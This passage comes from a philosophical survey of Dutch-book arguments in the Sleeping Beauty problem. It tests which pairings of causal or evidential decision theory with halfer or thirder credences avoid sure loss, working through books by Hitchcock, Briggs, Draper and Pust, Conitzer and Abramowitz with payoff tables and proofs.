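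Briggs argues that a Dutch book can reveal either incoherence or self-doubt. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, while someone who believes that she holds contradictory beliefs somewhere is doubting herself, and may well be right. To tell which of the two a book reveals, Briggs takes the bets a person has made and scores them in other possible worlds that fit what she has learned, including worlds where she would have bet differently. The race bets lose in all of these worlds, so they reveal incoherence. The woman who fears the drug is different. If nobody drugs her, she has made two bets and lost $49. The same two bets would win her $50 in a world where the drug takes effect, and she can't come out ahead there only because, once drugged, she would also buy back the promise. Her book reveals self-doubt, because her present opinions don't conflict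 but she expects, with good reason, that her later ones will be bad.

Briggs counts expected memory loss among the good reasons for self-doubt. But this does not excuse every agent discussed here, though they all know that they will forget, as an example from William Talbott shows. A woman is eating spaghetti. She knows that by tomorrow she will have forgotten what she ate, and will remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. Tonight she would pay $95 for a ticket worth $100 if this dinner is spaghetti. Tomorrow she would accept $15 for promising to pay $100 if it was. Together the two bets cost her $80.

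This is no longer a book under the conditions for a fair test. If the bookmaker makes the second offer only after spaghetti dinners, and she knows that, she can infer from the offer what she ate, so she declines. If he makes it after every dinner, she gains $15 on the nine days in ten when she ate something else. So forgetting alone doesn't produce a sure loss in this case when the test is fair and runs from before the dinner. It doesn't in Beauty's case either, since some pairings avoid a sure loss despite involving just as much forgetting as the others.

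### Agents unsure of their own beliefs

An agent may also be uncertain how confident it is. Zollman and Dorst compare two agents who face the same coin. Each knows that if the coin lands heads she will learn this and become certain, and that if it lands tails she will stay at 50 per cent. Her expected confidence in heads tomorrow is therefore 75 per cent, but her confidence today is 50 per cent, which violates Reflection. The first agent always knows her own degrees of belief but is unstable, because after tails she takes seriously a possibility she had ruled out the day before, that the coin landed heads and left her unsure. The second doesn't have this instability but lacks introspection. After tails she is 50 per cent confident of heads but isn't certain that she is. If she were certain, she could infer that the coin had landed tails.

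Today the bookmaker pays each agent 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads. Tomorrow he looks at the price she posts for such tickets. If it is $1, he does nothing, and she pays out on the ticket he holds. If it is 50 cents, he knows that the coin landed tails and sells her two worthless tickets. She loses 50 cents in both cases. The agent who lacks introspection, unlike the unstable agent, can avoid the loss by looking at her own price and drawing the same inference as the bookmaker. But she then satisfies Reflection from that moment on, so her violation of it lasts only until she acts.

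If the bookmaker must instead fix all his offers in advance, without reacting to her prices or answers, he can still make a book against the unstable agent but not against the other. Zollman and Dorst leave open whether this restriction is too strict. When an agent forgets between wakings, there is a separate reason for the restriction, at least from one waking to the next, because the agent has forgotten its earlier answers.

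They also argue that being open to a Dutch book can be the lesser evil. Suppose the agent who lacks introspection can't learn from her own behaviour. She could still obey Reflection by ignoring the news when the coin lands heads and keeping her credence at 50 per cent whatever happens. The bookmaker could no longer exploit her, but she would know less. Judging by her present credences, she should expect a later self who heeds the news to make any decision at least as well as one who ignores it, and sometimes better.

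All of this assumes that agents reliably act on their degrees of belief. If there is noise between belief and action, an agent can't infer its beliefs from its behaviour, but hardly any loss is certain either. Even someone who is 75 per cent sure of heads and 75 per cent sure of tails will sometimes turn down one of the two tickets that together guarantee her a loss. Zollman and Dorst suggest testing the underlying dispositions with the noise left out, but they admit it is unclear what the bookmaker should then be allowed to learn. This is less of a problem for a rule written as a calculation, because the rule specifies what the agent would do without noise.

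### If only the present moment can be irrational

If Hedden's objection in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012) is right, no loss of this kind counts against a rule. He begins by asking what a person's options are. It would be wonderful if someone had cured cancer two weeks ago, but it makes no sense to say that I ought to bring that about now, because I can't. Hedden holds that an option must be something the person can do and believes she can do, and that her options must depend only on her present beliefs and desires. He concludes that her only options are the decisions she can make right now.

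On this view, Beauty can decide about Sunday's bet on Sunday and about a waking bet when she wakes, but she can never choose the whole series of bets at once. If each decision was the best one open to her at the time, she was rational throughout, even if the decisions add up to a loss. This argument rests on Hedden's view that rationality depends only on a person's present state of mind, and so can't require her to make her choices fit those of her past or future selves.

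Briggs's point about planning counts against Hedden's view, since a person who owed her later selves no coherence could hardly make plans. But a defender of Hedden can answer that coherence over time may be useful without being required of anyone at a given moment. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept, and a Beauty who has to decide afresh at each waking and cannot bind herself may be as blameless as Hedden thinks.

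But his argument doesn't protect the rule she follows. Anyone who settles in advance how an agent will respond at every waking makes one decision at one moment. The organisation in Isbell's interpretation likewise makes one decision when it gives all its members a single set of instructions. It could have told them to decline every bet. If it chooses instructions that it could have known would lose money however the coin lands, it has chosen badly by Hedden's own standard, even if each member who follows them acts reasonably.

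## Testing for sure loss when every waking looks the same

In the simplest fair test, Beauty has the same information at every waking. The bookmaker makes one bet with her on Sunday, then sleeps and wakes when she does and offers her the same second bet at each waking. She knows the whole scheme in advance.

### Hitchcock's book against halfers

Hitchcock's bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket on Sunday that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands Tails. At each waking he sells her a ticket that costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed Heads. If she gives Heads probability 1/2 both on Sunday and at each waking, and considers only the bet being offered, both prices are fair and she has no reason to buy or refuse. We can make her want the waking bet by raising its gain on Heads from 10 to 11. Adding a penny to Sunday's winnings makes her want that bet too, and is too small to matter below.

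| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −15 | +15 |
| Monday's waking bet | +11 | −10 |
| Tuesday's waking bet | (asleep) | −10 |
| Total | −4 | −5 |

All four pairings accept Sunday's bet, because halfers and thirders agree on Sunday that Heads has probability 1/2. They differ over the waking bet. Under CDT, Beauty counts one loss of 10 on Tails. Under EDT she counts two, because she expects to do the same at both wakings.

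| Pairing | Expected gain from accepting the waking bet | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with halfing | 1/2 × 11 − 1/2 × 10 = 0.5 | Accepts |
| CDT with thirding | 1/3 × 11 − 2/3 × 10 = −3 | Refuses |
| EDT with halfing | 1/2 × 11 − 1/2 × 20 = −4.5 | Refuses |
| EDT with thirding | 1/3 × 11 − 2/3 × 20 = −9.67 | Refuses |

Only CDT with halfing leads to a sure loss. With any other pairing, Beauty holds only Sunday's bet, an ordinary gamble that she wins if the coin lands Tails. Single and double halfers get the same result because their credences differ only after Beauty learns what day it is.

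Conitzer's lecture slides, *Games of imperfect recall*, use amounts that need no added penny. The Sunday bet loses 12 on Heads and wins 13 on Tails, and the waking bet is the same as above. A halfer who follows CDT then loses 1 on Heads and 7 on Tails.

Hitchcock took his book as an argument for 1/3. Frank Arntzenius had already seen why it might fail: under EDT, a halfer is not willing to bet at even odds when she wakes, although she thinks Heads and Tails equally likely. Briggs reports that he compared Beauty's position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray. The comparison is exact for a halfer facing this waking bet. Her expected total winnings from the waking bets depend on what she does now and on what she does at the other waking, if there is one:

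| | Accepts at the other waking | Refuses at the other waking |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts now | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| Refuses now | −5 | 0 |

Accepting now is better by 0.5 in either column, so a halfer who follows CDT accepts. She reasons the same way at every waking, so she ends up with −4.5 when she could have had 0. A halfer who follows EDT compares only the top left and bottom right figures, and refuses. A thirder faces no dilemma, because accepting now lowers her expected winnings by 3 in both columns.

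Causal decision theorists think it is rational to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, even against a player who is certain to reason as they do, and they don't take the poor joint result as proof that either player made a mistake. Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, denies that being open to a Dutch book shows that a halfer is irrational, and the prisoner's dilemma suggests how a causal decision theorist could agree. But this defends only Beauty's individual choice at each waking. Anyone choosing a rule for her in advance would still want one that yields 0 instead of −4.5.

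Bradley and Leitgeb also reject Hitchcock's assumption that Beauty's degrees of belief should match the odds she finds fair, citing a peculiarity of her epistemic situation. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, found this criticism unconvincing, though they too had serious doubts about Hitchcock's argument. If Bradley and Leitgeb are right, a halfer may refuse the waking bet and keep her belief. She then needs some other rule for deciding which bets to take, and that rule must also be tested for sure loss.

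### The mirror book against evidential thirders

Hitchcock's Sunday bet moves money from Heads to Tails without changing Beauty's average result. If she always accepts the waking bet, she gains 11 on Heads and loses 20 on Tails, for an average of −4.5. The book works because a fair Sunday bet can spread this average loss over both outcomes. Stakes of 15.5 would make her lose 4.5 either way. With Hitchcock's stakes of 15, she loses 4 on Heads and 5 on Tails.

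The bookmaker can treat any waking bet in this way if its total payoff, averaged over Heads and Tails, is negative. We can therefore test whether a pairing is safe by looking for a waking bet with a negative average that an agent with that pairing would accept. For example, a bet that wins 1 at each of the two Tails wakings has a positive average if it loses less than 2 on Heads. Agents that combine CDT with thirding or EDT with halfing accept the bet if the loss is below 2. An agent that combines CDT with halfing accepts it only if the loss is below 1, so it undervalues bets on Tails and overvalues bets on Heads, which Hitchcock exploited. An agent that combines EDT with thirding accepts any loss below 4, so it overvalues bets on Tails.

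Briggs built a book to exploit that eagerness. The Sunday bet wins 15 on Heads and loses 15 on Tails. The waking bet loses 20 on Heads and wins 5 at each Tails waking, which makes it exactly fair for a thirder who follows EDT. Briggs adds a minute bonus to each payoff, and raising the 5 to 6 has the same effect in whole numbers. (Sunday's bet again needs a penny.)

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
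| Sunday's bet | +15 | −15 |
| Monday's waking bet | −20 | +6 |
| Tuesday's waking bet | (asleep) | +6 |
| Total | −5 | −3 |

| Pairing | Expected gain from accepting the waking bet | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with halfing | −1/2 × 20 + 1/2 × 6 = −7 | Refuses |
| CDT with thirding | −1/3 × 20 + 2/3 × 6 = −2.67 | Refuses |
| EDT with halfing | −1/2 × 20 + 1/2 × 12 = −4 | Refuses |
| EDT with thirding | −1/3 × 20 + 2/3 × 12 = 1.33 | Accepts |

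A thirder who follows EDT loses 5 on Heads and 3 on Tails because she counts the second waking twice, once in her beliefs and once in the payoff. Thirding therefore protects against a sure loss only when combined with the right decision theory.

### Why the other two pairings are safe

CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing avoid sure loss in both books, and Briggs proves that they avoid it in every book of this kind. The proof covers Beauty and any similar agent, with any number of possible worlds and any number of wakings in each. The EDT result is for double halfers.

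The two pairings have the same multiplying factor, so they accept exactly the same bets. For each possible world, Beauty multiplies

probability of the world on Sunday × number of wakings in it × payoff at each waking,

and she accepts if the sum over all worlds is positive.

Briggs then imagines a second agent who bets only once in each world. This agent has Beauty's Sunday probabilities and accepts a bet if its ordinary expected value is positive. She never repeats a bet, so she accepts the same bets under CDT and EDT. Paul Teller had proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against such an agent if her probabilities are coherent and she updates by conditionalization.

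Next, Briggs translates Beauty's bets into bets for this agent by multiplying each waking payoff by the number of wakings. Hitchcock's waking bet becomes a single bet that gains 11 on Heads and loses 20 on Tails, while Sunday's bet stays as it is. The agent accepts a translated bet exactly when Beauty accepts the original, because both calculate the same sum. The agent's payoff in each world also equals Beauty's total there. If a set of bets made Beauty lose money in every world, the translated set would do the same to the agent. Teller's result rules that out, so no set of bets that Beauty accepts can make her lose money in every world.

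The argument still holds when a bet pays the same at each waking in two worlds that contain different numbers of wakings. Suppose that Tails leads to two wakings or to four, with equal probability, and that a bet pays 6 at every Tails waking. Briggs multiplies by the expected number of wakings, which is three, so the second agent gets 18 on Tails while Beauty gets 12 or 24. If the bet instead lost 10 at each waking, the second agent would lose 30 and Beauty 20 or 40. In both cases Beauty does at least as well as the second agent in one of the two worlds, so if Beauty lost money in both worlds, the second agent would also lose money on Tails.

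The result also has a shorter proof. The sum in Beauty's test is the average of her total winnings from accepting a bet at every waking, as she would calculate it on Sunday. Each bet she accepts has a positive average, so any set of them does too. A set that loses money in every world has a negative average, so she would never accept all the bets in such a set.

The proof relies on the same three assumptions as Briggs's betting calculations. Conitzer points out that it also tacitly assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. An evidential halfer multiplies a payoff by the number of wakings because she can infer from her present choice what she does at all of them. If some of her wakings looked different, it would be less clear which ones to count. Conitzer exploits this gap by using rooms of different colours.

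### Telling Beauty that it is Monday

A single halfer who follows EDT refuses both of the waking bets above. Draper and Pust found a bet that she accepts. The bookmaker again bets with her on Sunday, but he makes the next bet only after someone has told her that it is Monday.

Suppose that Sunday's bet loses 15 on Heads and wins 15 on Tails, as in Hitchcock's book. On Monday, once Beauty knows the day, the bookmaker offers her a bet that wins 10 on Heads and loses 18 on Tails. A single halfer now gives Heads 2/3, so she values the bet at

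2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 18 = 0.67

and accepts. She loses 5 on Heads, because −15 + 10 = −5, and 3 on Tails, because 15 − 18 = −3. A double halfer and a thirder both give Heads 1/2 at this point. For them the bet is worth 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 18 = −4, and they refuse it.

EDT doesn't protect a single halfer from this Dutch book. It protected her from Hitchcock's because accepting a bet there meant accepting it twice on Tails. Once she knows that it is Monday, no other waking shares her information and the bookmaker offers the bet only once, so she bets according to her degree of belief whichever decision theory she follows. The book is also fair, since she knows everything that the bookmaker knows.

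Double halfers avoid this book, but if they follow CDT they can still lose to Hitchcock's, even if the bookmaker never bets with them on Sunday. At each waking, before anyone mentions the day, he can offer the bet that pays +11 on Heads and −10 on Tails. Then, on Monday only, he can announce the day and offer the bet that pays −15 on Heads and +15 on Tails. A double halfer considers this second bet fair, since she still gives Heads 1/2, and she takes it if he adds a penny. Ignoring the penny, her totals are again −4 on Heads and −5 on Tails. So she could not avoid a sure loss even if she were not bound by her Sunday self's bets.

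### Betting for long-run growth

All these calculations assume that Beauty wants to maximise her expected winnings. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, thinks this is a mistake for anyone who bets repeatedly. His example is a coin that adds 50 per cent to a player's money on heads and takes away 40 per cent on tails. The expected gain is 5 per cent a toss. But one win and one loss multiply the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who stakes everything on every toss will probably lose nearly all of it over many tosses.

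Abramowitz therefore has Beauty judge a bet by its effect on the long-run growth of her wealth. For each outcome, Beauty takes the factor by which it would multiply her wealth and raises that factor to the power of the outcome's probability. She then multiplies the results together and accepts the bet if the product exceeds 1. In 1956, J. L. Kelly worked out the best stakes for a bettor with this aim.

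If Beauty can choose her own stake at even odds, this rule tells her not to bet on Sunday. If she stakes a fraction b of her wealth on Tails at each waking, one Heads experiment and one Tails experiment together multiply her wealth by (1 − b)(1 + b)², which is largest when b = 1/3. A thirder who applies the rule when she wakes stakes the same fraction. Staking everything every time would maximise Beauty's expected wealth, but it would bankrupt her the first time she lost.

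Abramowitz then asks whether a bookmaker can make a book against an agent who judges bets by growth. A thirder accepts a waking bet if

(factor on Heads) × (factor on Tails)² > 1,

and a Sunday bet if its two factors multiply to more than 1. Multiplying the two conditions together shows that her overall factor on Heads times her overall factor on Tails is also more than 1. They can't both be below 1, so she cannot lose money whichever way the coin lands.

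Abramowitz's halfer leaves out the square. Suppose she starts with 100. Sunday's bet takes 40 per cent of her wealth on Heads and doubles it on Tails, and she accepts because 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The waking bet adds 50 per cent on Heads and takes 30 per cent on Tails, and she accepts because 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. On Heads she ends with 100 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 90. On Tails the waking bet hits her twice, and she ends with 100 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 98. (Abramowitz's own example has less round figures.)

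This result, which Abramowitz presents as one about halfers, depends on the decision theory as much as Hitchcock's did. The halfer leaves out the square because she counts only the present acceptance, as CDT directs. If she followed EDT, she would expect to accept at both Tails wakings and would count the 30 per cent loss twice. She would get 1.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.735 and refuse, as a thirder following CDT does. Taking logarithms turns Abramowitz's products into sums, and his proof for thirders then becomes the argument from averages above, with the logarithm of wealth in place of money. The verdicts on CDT with thirding, CDT with halfing and EDT with halfing are therefore the same whether Beauty cares about money or growth.

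Abramowitz also argues that no rational Beauty would accept the bets in Hitchcock's original book, because an endless run of equal stakes at even or nearly even odds is all but certain to ruin her. This objection matters only if the stakes are large relative to her wealth. Under his growth rule, a halfer who counts only the present bet accepts a gain of 11 against a loss of 10 whenever she has more than 110. If she starts with 300, and Sunday's bet loses 15 on Heads and wins 16 on Tails, she accepts both bets and ends with 296 whichever way the coin lands.

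### A defence of 1/2 that rejects CDT

*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* defends halfing by rejecting CDT for this problem. If Beauty should follow EDT, Hitchcock's Dutch book against halfers fails, and Briggs's Dutch book exposes thirders to a sure loss.

The paper also argues for 1/2 directly. In a game that pays 1 on Heads and 2 on Tails, about a third of the money comes from Heads in the long run, but nobody concludes that the coin lands heads a third of the time. According to the paper, thirders make this mistake when they count wakings. It adds that in Elga's version with a late toss, Beauty also learns that the coin hasn't been tossed yet when she hears that it is Monday. With an early toss, the paper argues, she should raise her credence in Heads to 2/3. But the calculation of 2/3 assumes probabilities of 1/2 for Monday with Heads and 1/4 for Monday with Tails, which no thirder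 accepts. The case for rejecting CDT therefore can't rely on these arguments for 1/2.

The paper raises three concerns about CDT. One is that CDT suits choices whose important influences lie in the past. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has already filled the boxes, but on Monday Beauty has yet to make Tuesday's choice. However, CDT depends on what an act causes, whatever the order of events. The householder in the drought can't influence her neighbours' watering, whether they water before or after she does. Beauty's choice on Monday likewise has no effect on Tuesday's, because the drug removes every trace of it.

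The paper also objects that both of Beauty's options look bad to her. A halfer who follows CDT and expects to accept at the other waking values accepting now at −4.5 and refusing at −5, as in the left column of the prisoner's dilemma. The paper argues that she should instead stay out of the experiment, or demand that it stop when she first hears of the bet. She would then lose nothing, but the same is true if she declines the bet at every waking. She wants to leave only because she expects to accept bets that she is free to refuse, and a Dutch book is meant to expose that fault. CDT doesn't force the fault on her, since a thirder who follows CDT expects to refuse at the other waking, values refusing now at 0 and has no reason to leave.

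The remaining concern is about a version with 100 wakings on Tails. The paper suggests that Beauty is more likely to choose differently at different wakings when there are so many, so CDT ought to suit the case better. Yet a halfer who follows CDT loses more as the number of wakings grows. With the waking bet from Hitchcock's book, she gains 11 on Heads and loses 1,000 on Tails. The loss grows because she keeps the probability of Heads at 1/2 and counts only one bet. A thirder gives Heads a probability of only 1/101, values the bet at about −9.8 and refuses it. Like the worry about two bad options, this counts against combining CDT with halfing, which Hitchcock's book had already ruled out, and gives a thirder no reason to abandon CDT.

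The paper's rejection of double halfing creates a further difficulty. The paper argues that only a real change in the world could justify departing from conditionalization, and that nothing about the coin changes after Sunday. It therefore gives Heads 2/3 once Beauty learns that it is Monday, which exposes her to Draper and Pust's bet under EDT as well as CDT. A halfer who wants to use EDT to avoid the sure loss has to be a double halfer. The paper does not discuss Draper and Pust's bet.

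### Why bets cannot choose between the survivors

CDT with thirding and EDT with double halfing accept the same bets whenever Beauty has the same information at every waking. Both therefore earn the same amount, and her bets don't reveal which of the two she follows. Betting arguments support only the conditional advice that she should be a thirder if she follows CDT and a double halfer if she follows EDT.

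Berry Groisman thinks the dispute about Beauty's beliefs comes from an ambiguous question. Suppose an experimenter repeatedly tosses a coin, putting one green ball into a box for each Heads and two red balls for each Tails. The chance that he puts in a green ball on a given toss is 1/2, but the chance that a ball later drawn at random from the box is green is 1/3. Groisman thinks Beauty's question is more like asking about the draw, while *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* treats it as more like asking about the toss. Beauty's bets can't show who is right, because she can reach the same decisions from either answer.

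Briggs proposes stability as a tie-breaker that does not depend on betting. A good rule for self-locating beliefs should not change Beauty's confidence in Heads when she learns something unrelated to the coin. Titelbaum's coloured papers change a double halfer's confidence in Heads but not a thirder's, and Briggs counts this in favour of thirding. A double halfer can accept the instability, since it has not yet cost her any money if she follows EDT.

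## Testing for sure loss when wakings look different

So far, Beauty's wakings have all looked the same to her. In practice, wakings differ in many small ways, most of them unrelated to the coin. Even an irrelevant difference can change which pairings avoid a sure loss, and it causes the most trouble for halfers who follow EDT.

### Coloured papers

The coloured papers come from Titelbaum's *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (2008). Chance decides whether Beauty sees red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. Suppose she wakes and sees red.

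The paper gives her a name for the present day, "the red-paper day", that she could already use on Sunday. She can therefore treat her waking as ordinary news, namely that she is awake on the red-paper day. On Sunday she couldn't be sure of this. After Tails she wakes on both days, so she is certain to be awake on that one. After Heads there is only an even chance, because the red paper may come out on Tuesday, when she is asleep. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in Heads should be

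(1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

Double halfing also gives 1/3 here, although it gives 1/2 in the original problem.

Titelbaum thinks the answer should be 1/3 in both. An opponent may object that the papers have changed the problem. In reply, Titelbaum considers the moment when Beauty has woken but hasn't yet looked at the paper. She knows that she will see red or blue, and that her confidence will be 1/3 whichever she sees. Her confidence should therefore already be 1/3, and at that moment she is in the same position as in the original problem.

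A double halfer can resist this step. When she sees red, she learns that at least one waking has red paper, and when she sees blue, that at least one has blue. After Tails both are true, so her rule doesn't require her earlier confidence in Heads to lie between the two later values. It is still odd that she keeps that confidence at 1/2 until she looks, when she can foresee that it will fall to 1/3 whatever colour she sees.

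Coloured paper isn't essential. Titelbaum points out that a fly in the room or an experimenter's cough will also lower a double halfer's confidence in Heads, as long as she isn't certain that the same thing happens at her other waking. Suppose a fly comes in with probability r at each waking, independently of everything else. The chance of at least one waking with a fly is r after Heads and 2r − r² after Tails. If she sees a fly, her confidence in Heads becomes

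r ÷ (r + 2r − r²) = 1 ÷ (3 − r).

If r is 1/10, she gives Heads a probability of about 0.34 when she sees a fly and about 0.48 when she doesn't. In a realistic case, anyone who wakes up notices many such details, and the exact combination is very unlikely to recur, so a double halfer would give Heads a probability close to 1/3.

This instability need not cost her money. Suppose she follows EDT and considers a bet that pays 1 at each Tails waking. Before she looks at the paper, she gives Heads probability 1/2 and counts two wins on Tails, so she accepts if the loss on Heads is below 2. After she sees red, she gives Heads probability 1/3. If she takes her choice as evidence only about wakings with red paper, she now counts one win on Tails, but she still accepts if the loss is below 2, because the higher probability of Tails exactly offsets the win she no longer counts.

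But she may think she would choose the same way whichever colour she saw. She then still counts two wins on Tails, and her limit rises to 4, the same as for a thirder who follows EDT. Briggs's book against evidential thirders now works against her too, because she accepts its waking bet whatever the colour of the paper.

A halfer might avoid this loss by denying that seeing the paper should change her confidence in Heads. Conitzer (2015) observes in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* that halfers disagree about how to extend their position to new examples and don't always state a general rule. He reports an objection from John Pittard, who thought that halfers should find an interpretation of their view that keeps Heads at 1/2 when Beauty sees the paper. Conitzer shows that single halfing does this. A single halfer who follows EDT refuses Briggs's waking bet, but she loses to Draper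 and Pust's book instead.

### White, black and grey rooms

To keep this dispute from affecting his argument, Conitzer changed the experiment so that halfers and thirders would agree about what Beauty should believe. In his version she always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and still forgets the Monday waking. When she wakes, she can learn only the colour of the room.

Two fair coins determine the colours of the rooms she wakes in. The first lands White or Black and decides Monday's room. The second lands Grey or Opposite and decides Tuesday's. If it lands Grey, Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands Opposite, Tuesday's room is black after a white Monday and white after a black Monday. The four possible sequences of rooms each have probability 1/4.

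On Sunday a bookmaker sells her a ticket that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands Grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a ticket that costs 24 and pays 33 if that coin landed Opposite. He offers nothing in a grey room. If she buys every ticket, her gains and losses are:

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
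| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday's room bet | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday's room bet | (no bet) | +9 | +9 | (no bet) |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Sunday's bet is attractive on any view. It wins 22 or loses 20 with equal probability, so its expected gain is 1.

Suppose she wakes in a white room. She can rule out the sequence black then grey, which contains no white room. The other three sequences were equally likely beforehand, and each contains exactly one white waking out of two. Thirding, double halfing and single halfing therefore all give each of these sequences a probability of 1/3, so the probability that the second coin landed Opposite is 2/3.

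Under CDT she counts only the bet in front of her:

value of accepting = 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2.

She refuses. Under EDT she asks what she would expect if she learned that she was going to accept. The black room differs from the white one only in colour, and the bookmaker offers the same bet in both, so if she accepts here she should expect to accept there too. In the two sequences that contain both rooms, she would win twice:

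value of accepting = 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4.

She accepts. The same reasoning leads her to accept in a black room, so she makes the bet wherever the bookmaker offers it and loses 2 in every sequence. The test is fair, because the offers depend only on the colour of the room, which she can see.

A single halfer could still dispute the probabilities by changing her reference class, the set of moments she treats herself as drawn from. If she leaves out the grey wakings, only the white waking counts in the white-then-grey sequence, so that sequence gets probability 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. Under EDT she would value the bet at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3 and refuse. Conitzer doubts that anyone could justify leaving out the grey rooms without pointing to the bets, and Beauty's beliefs about the coins should not depend on which bets a bookmaker offers.

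### Why the room bet looks better than it is

If Beauty always accepts the room bet, she wins 18 on Opposite and loses 24 on Grey. Before the experiment, this plan is worth

1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3.

Yet under EDT she values accepting at 4 in either room. To find the source of the gap, we can sort her winnings by the room in which she makes the bet:

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
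|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet in the white room | −24 | +9 | +9 | (no bet) |
| Bet in the black room | (no bet) | +9 | +9 | −24 |

In the white room she has ruled out the last column. Over the three remaining columns, the white-room bet averages (−24 + 9 + 9) ÷ 3 = −2, and under CDT she would act on that figure. Under EDT she also adds the black-room bet, which averages (0 + 9 + 9) ÷ 3 = 6 over the same columns. The black-room bet loses only in the column she has ruled out, so she counts all of its wins and none of its losses. In a black room she makes the same mistake with the bets swapped, because her evidence then rules out the only sequence in which the white-room bet loses.

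This couldn't happen when all the wakings looked the same. An evidential halfer counted several acceptances in that case too, but waking never ruled out a course of events in which she would have made the bet. Here she considers the white and black wakings together when she values the bet, but separately when she forms her beliefs. Conitzer thinks the fault lies with EDT, since nobody seriously disputes her beliefs.

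CDT with thirding avoids the problem however many colours there are. For each kind of information, a thirder multiplies

probability of each course on Sunday × number of wakings in it with that information × payoff at each,

and accepts if the sum over all courses is positive. For the white-room bet the sum is 1/4 × (−24 + 9 + 9) = −1.5. As with identical wakings, the sum is her average gain from accepting at every waking with that information, so the bets she accepts can't together lose money in every case. Briggs's proof thus extends to different-looking wakings for a thirder who follows CDT. It also extends to a double halfer who follows EDT, provided that her choice tells her nothing about what she does when she has different information. Without that proviso, her expected winnings in the other room depend on whether she accepts in this one, so they no longer cancel out of the comparison.

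### Counting only identical wakings

An evidential decision theorist might avoid the Dutch book by adopting the proviso as a rule and treating her choice as evidence only about wakings with exactly the same information. In the white room, she would then hold her black-room choice fixed, value the bet at −2 and refuse it. The formal version of EDT with double halfing that Tewolde and colleagues use includes this restriction.

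Conitzer considers the restriction unreasonable. If we see Kim treat someone on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we have a special reason not to, such as knowing that she hears badly in her right ear and finds this frustrating. Similarly, Beauty's choice in a white room is good evidence about her choice in a black room unless colour affects how she decides.

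Conitzer needs only one version of the story in which EDT leads to a sure loss, so his argument still works if the restriction is sensible in other versions. For example, a neurological examination might have shown Beauty that she uses one part of her brain to decide in white rooms and an entirely separate part in black ones. But it might equally have shown that the colour of the room has no influence on the part of her brain that makes decisions. If she knew that, she could hardly maintain that her choice in one room told her nothing about her choice in the other.

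The link between the rooms doesn't have to be perfect either. Conitzer notes that the book still works if Beauty is only 99 per cent confident that she would choose the same way in the other room. With his stakes, she accepts as long as learning that she accepts here, rather than refuses, raises the probability that she accepts there by more than one third. A bookmaker can exploit a weaker link by changing the stakes. Suppose the rise is only 10 percentage points, and the room bet loses 19 on Grey and wins 9 on Opposite. The white-room bet alone is worth −1/3, but the link adds 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so she accepts. Always accepting loses 0.5 on average, and a Sunday bet of 18.5 on Grey at even odds turns this into a loss of 0.5 in every sequence. (Adding a penny to Sunday's winnings makes her want that bet.) So to be safe from books of this kind, she must deny that there is any link between the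 rooms.

The restriction also removes much of what made EDT different from CDT. Beauty never sees the same colour twice in this experiment, so each information set comes up at most once. In such cases EDT with double halfing gives the same advice as CDT with thirding, and her choices are no longer evidence about anything that could change her decision. If flies and coughs make every real waking unique, this will be true of most real agents. The householder in the drought would also have to ignore what her watering suggests about her neighbours, since none of them has exactly her information. A person can still adopt the restriction as a stipulation, and it does protect her from this Dutch book.

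### Two Beauties with good memories

The problem may also arise for agents that don't forget. Conitzer replaces the single Beauty with two women, White and Black, who share a bank account and want only to maximize its balance. Only White wakes with probability 1/4, only Black wakes with probability 1/4, and both wake at the same time in separate rooms with probability 1/2. They can't communicate.

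On Sunday each woman takes half of the original Sunday bet, so she wins 11 if only one of them wakes and loses 10 if both do. A woman who wakes can then make a bet that loses 24 if she is the only one awake and wins 9 if both are.

| | Only White wakes | Both wake | Only Black wakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bets together | +22 | −20 | +22 |
| White's waking bet | −24 | +9 | (no bet) |
| Black's waking bet | (no bet) | +9 | −24 |
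| Joint account | −2 | −2 | −2 |

When White wakes, she knows who she is and what day it is, and she has forgotten nothing. The dispute between halfers and thirders therefore doesn't arise, and ordinary conditionalization gives a probability of 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3 that Black is awake too. If the women are psychological twins, White should expect Black to do whatever she does. Under EDT, she then values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts it, as does Black.

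A single bookmaker who dealt with both women would know more than either of them. Conitzer therefore uses two bookmakers, who also share an account. Each sleeps and wakes at the same times as one of the women.

Conitzer admits that a loss shared by two people is less clear evidence that anyone is irrational. Two rational players with different aims can also do badly in a prisoner's dilemma, but White and Black want exactly the same thing.

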